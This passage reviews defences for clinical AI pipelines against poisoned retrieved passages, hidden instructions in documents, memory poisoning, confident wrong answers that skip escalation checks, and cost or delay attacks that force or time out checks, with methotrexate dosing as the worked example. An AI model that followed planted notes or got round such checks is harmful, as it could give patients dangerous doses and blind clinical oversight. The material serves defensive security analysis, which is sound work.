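Xiang and colleagues tested the method with one planted passage among ten, on 100 questions from each of several general-knowledge sets. With the small model Mistral-7B, they certified correct answers to 71% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 81% accuracy without an attack. For short written answers, the keyword version had a certified accuracy of 38%. Its measured accuracy under two attacks was 72%, with an attack success rate of 15%. Without the defense, accuracy was 5% under one attack and 16% under the other. The best possible attack on the keyword version would leave its accuracy on these questions between 38% and 72%.

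RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary call with all ten passages. The factor is well below ten because each separate call processes less text. Clinical use could cost more, since every call must also include the patient's notes. With 1,500 tokens of notes, ten 500-token passages and 500-token answers, an ordinary Sonnet call costs $0.018 and ten separate calls cost $0.09, five times as much.

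The guarantee also doesn't cover the patient's notes. If the false sentence is in a referral letter, all ten calls read it. The method also needs several useful passages, and a drug reference may have only one entry on methotrexate, which a single planted passage could equal in votes. Reading passages separately works poorly for questions that depend on combining them, such as when one gives the dose and another the adjustment for kidney disease. Grouping passages helps but leaves fewer votes.

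*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem. It also gets a separate answer from each document, but then uses a small model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It picks the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, breaking ties in favour of documents that the search engine ranks higher. The main model then reads that set together. For ten documents, this takes ten calls, up to 45 comparisons and a final call.

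The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini when one of ten documents contained hidden instructions. The question scores are accuracies, and another model scored the biographies out of 100.

| Method | Questions, no attack | Questions, lowest under attack | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, lowest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 49% | 81.0 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 71% | 68% | 61.2 | 60.4 |
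| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 80.1 | 77.9 |

ReliabilityRAG loses almost no ordinary accuracy, but its guarantee rests on more assumptions. It requires that at most a fifth of the documents be false and that the checking model make few errors. With ten documents, two of them false, the theorem holds only if the checking model wrongly reports a contradiction in less than about 6% of pairs of genuine answers. The model's published accuracy is about 91% on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These results suggest that the condition could fail in practice, although neither test involves comparing clinical answers. Shen and colleagues also assume that search rankings are hard to manipulate, which is more plausible for a major web search engine than for a hospital's own document search.

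*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra model calls by comparing documents as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It finds a combination of documents whose embedding is close to those of more than half of all possible combinations. On one set of web questions, with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, the attack success rate was 1% and accuracy was 71%. But the guarantee only limits how far an attacker can shift the combined embedding. Two sentences that differ only in "weekly" and "daily" may have very similar embeddings, so a small shift could still be dangerous.

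A majority certificate doesn't automatically cover the search step either. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) points out that such a certificate protects a single winner, while a search tool passes on several documents. A poisoned document can therefore do harm even if it ranks third.

Some defences lower the attack success rate further by answering fewer questions. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 2.1%, compared with 14.3% for RobustRAG and 27.5% with no defence. But with no attack, the system answered only 60% of questions, and 78 to 86% of those answers were correct. A clinician would have to find answers to the other 40% elsewhere.

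### Poisoned memory

Some assistants save notes from conversations and retrieve them later. A user could tell the assistant that the clinic now gives methotrexate daily, and the assistant might retrieve that note when another clinician asks about the drug. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites an earlier study in which attacks through ordinary questions succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets, but describes the test conditions as largely idealised.

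*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) combines two defences. The server signs each note with a secret key when the assistant saves it, and the assistant ignores notes without a valid signature. In Sharma's tests, this stopped every attack that wrote directly to the database. It can't stop an attack by a legitimate user, because the server signs whatever the assistant saves from the conversation.

To limit the damage from such a user, the program retrieves 20 notes and has the model answer five times, each time from five notes drawn at random. If one of the 20 notes is false, each draw has a 25% chance of including it. The false note can win a majority only if it appears in at least three of the five draws, which has probability

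10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.104.

This is the same majority formula as in the original security argument, but the independence now comes from the program, which makes a new random draw each time, rather than from the models. The calculation allows for a false note that misleads the model whenever it appears, but it assumes that the model would not make the same mistake without the note.

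Attacks succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials, within the 10.4% limit. In a separate test where the attacker had to plant the note through normal conversation, SMSR cut attack success from 65.3% to 5.3%. An uncertified defence that compares answers with and without the notes did slightly better than SMSR in the main test, at 3.8%, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on the success rate of a new attack.

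The guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker adds false notes. The limit rises to 40% with two false notes and 68% with three. With three, most draws include at least one false note, so making more draws would raise the limit further. Retrieving 57 notes instead of 20 brings the limit for three false notes back to about 10%, but each draw of five covers a smaller share of the retrieved notes.

SMSR makes ten calls per question, five to answer and five for a judge model to label the answers "correct", "malicious" or "neither". Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%. Sharma counts the judge's labels rather than exact wording, which is easy to exploit. In a test of 15 scenarios, the attack succeeded in 14 when the program counted identical wording and in two when it counted labels, because correct answers varied in phrasing and false ones did not. But a judge that reliably recognised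 malicious answers could block them without a vote. Sharma used invented company policies, so the results are weak evidence of whether a judge would recognise a plausible but false dose.

Signatures can also give false notes too much authority. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes how an assistant can summarise an untrusted note and save the summary as its own. The proposed defence keeps the original source attached to the information, and an untrusted note gains authority only if independent sources support it. The design has machine-checked proofs, and its measured attack success rate was 0% across eight models, compared with up to 68% for existing defences. The proofs concern where information came from, so a trusted source that is wrong would still mislead the assistant.

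### Applying the guarantees to clinical questions

None of the certified accuracies above comes from clinical data. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested clinical reasoning with poisoned evidence and found that no fixed strategy was safe with both clean and poisoned sources. For each question, its system learns to choose a strategy, such as retrieving documents or verifying an answer. It matched the best competitor's average accuracy and did far better in the worst conditions. These results are measured rather than guaranteed, so a new attack could do more damage.

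A hospital could apply the counting argument to methotrexate dosing without training any models. The pipeline would read five drug references from separate publishers, one at a time, count the answer from each as one vote, and release an answer only if it led by at least three votes. Altering one reference changes the lead by at most two, so a single altered reference could not have changed the winner. If all five genuine references lead to "weekly", an attacker would have to alter four of them to get "daily" released, or two to block the answer. The patient's letter and the program that counts the votes would still need separate protection.

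## Checking only some cases, and attacks on cost

Most cases are easy, so a hospital can save money by running the full set of checks only on the hard ones. In this arrangement, called escalation, a cheap first stage answers every case and sends on only those it can't settle. If the first stage costs c₁, the second costs c₂ and a share *r* of cases goes on, the expected cost per case is

cost = c₁ + r × c₂

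Suppose the second stage uses six times as much compute as the first, and 15% of cases need it. The average case then uses 1 + 0.15 × 6 = 1.9 times as much compute as the first stage alone, compared with 7 times if every case goes through both.

*Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) credits FrugalGPT, an early system of this kind, with cutting costs by up to 98%. The savings shrink when the first model is unreliable, because every escalated case also needs a full answer from the stronger model. In the example, if more than five sixths of cases were escalated, using only the second stage would be cheaper.

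Averages are less useful for waiting times. If the first stage takes 4 seconds and the second takes 20, the average wait is 7 seconds, but the actual wait is 4 seconds in 85% of cases and 24 seconds in the rest.

### How ConfAgents decides that one answer is enough

ConfAgents, the pipeline that Zhao and colleagues built for medical exam questions, makes this decision by conformal prediction, a method that uses past cases with known answers to set an error rate in advance. It has five steps:

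1. One model reads the question and gives each possible answer a probability.
2. The software finds similar past questions and scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the right answer surprised the model.
3. The software sets a threshold that about 95% of these scores do not exceed. With 99 past questions, it is the 95th smallest score.
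4. The software scores each answer to the new question in the same way and keeps those at or below the threshold.
5. If one answer remains, the pipeline releases it. If several remain, the case escalates.

With a threshold of 0.85, the pipeline keeps only answers with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model assigns 0.90 to "weekly" and 0.07 to "daily", the pipeline keeps only "weekly" and releases it. If the model assigns them 0.70 and 0.25, the pipeline keeps both and escalates the case.

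There may also be no answer left. If the model gave high probabilities to the right answers to the past questions, the threshold might be 0.3, and a new case with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would leave nothing. Zhao and colleagues give rules only for cases where one or several answers remain. A hospital should escalate cases with no remaining answer too, since the model's confidence is plainly low.

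For an escalated case, the first model recruits a specialist agent for each medical field that the remaining answers involve. Each specialist breaks the problem into smaller questions, looks them up in the Merck Manual and writes a report. If the evidence is unclear, it repeats this up to three times. The first model then reads the reports and gives the final answer.

Zhao and colleagues compared this design with two variants on MedQA, using DeepSeek-V3:

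| When the pipeline escalates | Accuracy | Time per question | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 76.5% | 193 s | 100% |
| When several answers remain (ConfAgents) | 75.7% | 66 s | 36% |
| When confidence is below a simple threshold | 67.8% | 110 s | 55% |

ConfAgents saved about two thirds of the time and tokens. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the 0.8-point loss could easily be due to chance. The simple threshold saved less than ConfAgents and seems to have chosen less useful cases to escalate.

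The 5% target error rate limits how often the right answer falls outside the remaining set, averaged over all cases. If a third of cases escalate, up to 7.5% of the answers released at the first stage could be wrong without exceeding that limit. The proof also assumes that past and new cases are drawn in the same way from the same source. ConfAgents picks a new set of similar questions for each case, which may suit it better but departs from that assumption.

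The published figures give some reason to doubt that the error rate stayed within the 5% limit. Judging by the savings, roughly a third of the questions were escalated. A plain call to DeepSeek-V3 got about 34% of them wrong. If the first stage did no better, it would have had to escalate at least 29 wrong answers per 100 questions to stay within the limit, so it could have escalated very few right ones. Either more questions were escalated than that estimate, the first stage was more accurate than a plain call, or the error rate exceeded 5%.

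### Other ways to trigger a check

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) describes a healthcare safety system with several tiers of agents. A case moves to the next tier if any agent in the current tier, or the tier's consensus, flags it. If three agents each independently flag 5% of ordinary cases, about 14% of those cases would escalate. An attacker can therefore waste money by getting just one agent to flag a case, but avoiding scrutiny requires keeping all of them from flagging it. In an optional variant, agents in the next tier can reject the case and send it back, which gives an attacker another way to avoid scrutiny.

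MDAgents, another medical framework, uses a model to rate how complex each question is and recruits agents to match. Whether this saves tokens seems to depend on the model. In the GPT-4o tests by Zhao and colleagues, MDAgents used 36% as many tokens as MedAgents, which holds a full discussion every time. *TeamMedAgents* (Mishra, Arvan and Zalake, 2026) tested both on Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, and MDAgents used slightly more tokens than MedAgents. It also used 7.6 times as many as the paper's own framework, which averaged 2,748 tokens per question and also rates complexity but recruits only two to four agents. A small model may misjudge which questions are hard, and its mistakes add fewer tokens when the team is always small.

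Most escalation pipelines use a separate small model to decide whether the first answer is good enough, according to Sun, Chen and Li (2026) in *When Efficiency Backfires*. Pipelines also commonly escalate based on the first model's own confidence. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) compares several ways to measure this confidence, using Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on medical and school science questions. A model can work well as the first stage without being the most accurate. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B made the best first stage despite mediocre results on its own, because it was better at checking its own answers.

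### How well confidence separates right from wrong

Martinez (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*, tested a more careful way to measure confidence. Four copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, play specialists in different fields. Each answers the question, explains its reasoning and states its confidence. In a step called two-phase verification, each specialist then writes four questions about the facts in its explanation and answers them twice, once without the explanation and once with it. If the two sets of answers differ, the software lowers that specialist's confidence.

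The main test used 250 MedQA questions on which the four specialists had disagreed. With no verification, a single specialist's average confidence was 0.899, but only 54.4% of its answers were right. The full system had an average confidence of 0.569 and was right 59.2% of the time, so its confidence was much closer to its accuracy.

But escalation depends on whether wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect signal 1. The full system scored 0.630, against 0.574 for the single specialist, but with 250 questions the gain could be due to chance.

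Suppose the first stage is wrong on 200 of 1,000 cases and the hospital escalates the 150 with the lowest confidence. A perfect confidence signal would catch 150 of the errors, and picking cases at random would catch about 30. A signal with an AUROC of 0.63 would catch about 50, if confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers. With that signal, about 150 wrong answers would go straight to the clinician.

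Martinez deliberately chose hard questions and used a small model, so confidence may work better on ordinary cases or with a stronger model. Running time is also a problem. On one laptop graphics processor, the full system took 833 minutes for the 250 questions, 7.2 times as long as the single specialist's 116 minutes. Using it as a trigger would therefore take about as much processing time as checking every case in the earlier example.

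### A confident wrong answer never meets the other models

If a doctored letter makes the first model confidently answer "daily", the pipeline releases that answer without further checks. The attacker has to fool only one component, so multiplying the failure rates of several components doesn't give the attack's chance of success. The false sentence causes both the wrong answer and the skipped check, because the more it sways the model, the more confident the wrong answer becomes.

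The overall attack success rate is therefore

P(success) = P(first stage releases the wrong answer) + P(case escalates) × P(second stage fails, given escalation).

Suppose a letter fools the first model 20% of the time, and in three quarters of those cases the model is confident enough to answer alone. The attack then succeeds in 15% of attempts without reaching a second stage, so no second stage, however large, can bring the rate below 15%. If another 15% of attempts escalate to a majority vote of five independent models, which fails 5.8% of the time, the attack's overall success rate is 15.9%. Using the same vote on every case would lower it to 5.8%.

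Conformal prediction doesn't solve this, because a letter written to deceive the model doesn't come from the same source as the past cases. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger may be unreliable for cases unlike those in its data. In ConfAgents, the first model also writes the final answer after an escalation, even if the letter has already misled it.

Sun and colleagues attacked escalation pipelines by adding text to the query. They tested 33 configurations on nine general datasets, none of them clinical. The largest drop in accuracy, 84.6%, came from attacks that aimed only at accuracy.

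They also prove that such a pipeline makes more errors than its strongest model would alone, provided that model is at least as accurate as the earlier ones on the cases they keep, and more accurate on some. The extra error is the share of cases that stop early multiplied by the difference in error rate on those cases. If 85% of doctored cases stop at a first model that is wrong on 18% of them, and the strong model would be wrong on 6%, escalation adds about 10 percentage points to the error rate, making the pipeline less secure than the strong model alone.

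### Random audits and checks based on harm

A hospital can send a random sample of confident answers to the second stage. Auditing 10% of them in the earlier example raises the share of fully checked cases from 15% to 23.5%, and compute from 1.9 to 2.4 times the baseline. This barely protects an individual patient, because 90% of the doctored letters that pass the first stage still avoid the audit. Audits are better at exposing a campaign, because after 22 such letters there is a 90% chance that at least one has been audited, although the second stage still has to detect the error.

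Audits also let the hospital measure how often confident answers are wrong, which it can't do from escalated cases alone. An audit that runs after the answer is released adds no waiting time, but the clinician may already have acted on the answer.

The other response is to choose which cases to check by their potential harm. The pipeline would always run the second stage for cases involving a drug such as methotrexate, insulin or warfarin, however confident the first model is. If 20% of cases qualify and 15% of the rest escalate as before, the pipeline fully checks 32% of cases at 2.9 times the baseline cost.

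| What goes to the second stage | Share fully checked | Cost | Chance that a confident "daily" gets checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence cases | 15% | 1.9 | 0% |
| The same, plus 10% random audits | 23.5% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Low-confidence cases and high-risk drugs | 32% | 2.9 | 100% |
| All of these | 38.8% | 3.3 | 100% |
| Every case | 100% | 7.0 | 100% |

The pipeline should use a fixed list to identify high-risk drugs in the prescribing system and the proposed answer. If a model decided from the letter how dangerous the case was, the attacker could mislead that model too. A fixed list won't catch harm that doesn't involve a listed drug, such as a missed cancer, so some random audits are worth keeping.

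For many hospitals, the saving from checking only some cases may not justify the risk. If the first stage costs $0.009 per case, checking every case costs about $0.046 more per case than escalating 15% of them, or about $3,400 a year for a department with 73,000 cases. Hospitals have a stronger reason to check selectively if waiting time is a concern or if the software runs on every note and order.

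### Forcing the expensive checks

An attacker can also push cases to the second stage to waste money or cause delay. In *Forced Deferral*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this with general image questions by adding a patterned border that lowers the first model's confidence. In one test, the average probability that the model assigned to its own answer fell from 0.87 to 0.04. Nearly all the questions then went to the stronger model, and simple image clean-up did not restore normal behaviour.

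The answers became more accurate because a better model was giving them. Liu and colleagues consider a user who wants the provider to pay for the expensive model. In a hospital, the attack would do harm by raising the bill and lengthening the queue. Using the earlier cost figures, sending every case to the second stage raises the average from 1.9 to 7, or about 3.7 times. A pipeline that already checks every case isn't exposed to this attack.

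Other attacks make individual steps use more resources. *Energy-Latency Manipulation of Multi-modal Large Language Models via Verbose Samples* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes altering images and videos so that models write much longer outputs. Energy use and waiting time rose roughly in line with output length. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on vision pipelines in which a detector passes each object it finds to further models. The attack identifies the path through the pipeline that uses the most resources and steers inputs onto it.

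| Study | What increased | Size of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Token cost | up to 2.5 times |
| Sun and colleagues | Running time | up to 2.1 times |
| Gao and colleagues, images | Output length | 7.9 to 8.6 times |
| Gao and colleagues, videos | Output length | 4.0 to 4.1 times |
| Li and colleagues, full access to the models | Computation | 329 to 2,407 times |
| Li and colleagues, attack built on a stand-in model | Computation | 3.6 to 58 times |

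The AESOP figures are so large because one image can produce hundreds of false detections, each of which starts more work. The five pipelines tested used untrained or partly trained models, so the figures show what the pipeline structure allows more than how a working product would perform. In a version with fully trained models, attack images cut throughput from 0.578 to 0.006 images a second. A single altered image among 100 roughly halved throughput.

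A committee of five models makes a fixed number of calls, so an attacker cannot multiply its work in this way. But a clinical pipeline that runs a separate check on every drug or finding in a letter resembles the vision pipelines, because a letter that lists 200 drugs would start 200 checks. The hospital should limit the number of checks per document and have a person review any document that exceeds the limit.

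### Output caps and time limits

A model stops writing when it produces an end marker or reaches a preset maximum number of tokens, so the maximum limits the damage from an input that lengthens outputs. In the earlier Sonnet example, a call with a 500-token answer costs $0.009. An answer eight times as long would raise this to $0.044, but with a maximum of 1,000 tokens the call can't cost more than $0.014.

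The cap can also cut off something important, such as a warning to stop methotrexate if the patient has an infection. The software should treat an answer that reaches the cap as a failed call and not count it as a vote.

A time limit restricts the wait in the same way, but the hospital has to decide what happens when a check does not finish. If the pipeline releases the first model's answer, an attacker who can slow the second stage enough can bypass it. In the earlier example, the attack success rate would return to 20%, the rate for a single model, even if the hospital sent every case to be checked. If the pipeline withholds the answer instead, the same attacker can prevent clinicians from getting one.

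The right choice depends on which error is worse for the patient. A methotrexate dose can usually wait, so the pipeline should withhold the schedule and show the clinician the drug reference entry with a notice that the check did not finish. For a patient with suspected sepsis, it should show the first answer immediately, clearly marked as unchecked. In both cases, the pipeline can still run simple coded rules, which take almost no time.

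The system also needs a rule for missing votes. If a majority of five models requires three votes, it should still require three when two models time out. A program that counts only the answers it receives would accept two votes out of three, so an attacker could delay two models and fool two others instead of fooling three.

Dropping excess work can hide the problem. Li and colleagues limited the queues between models in their trained pipeline, which restored throughput to between 50% and 69% of normal but discarded about 96% of the detections, regardless of whether they were real. A hospital dashboard that showed only response times would look healthy even if most of the checks were no longer running. The hospital should also track how many checks start, finish and time out.

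Li and colleagues suggest a separate work budget for each path through the pipeline, so that unusual demand shows up as a missed quota. The budget also needs protection. Suppose a department with 200 patients a day expects 30 escalations and budgets for at most 50. An attacker who forces 20 unnecessary checks uses up the spare capacity, and later cases may go unchecked. Reserving part of the budget for high-risk drugs and limiting how much any one sender can use would make this attack harder.
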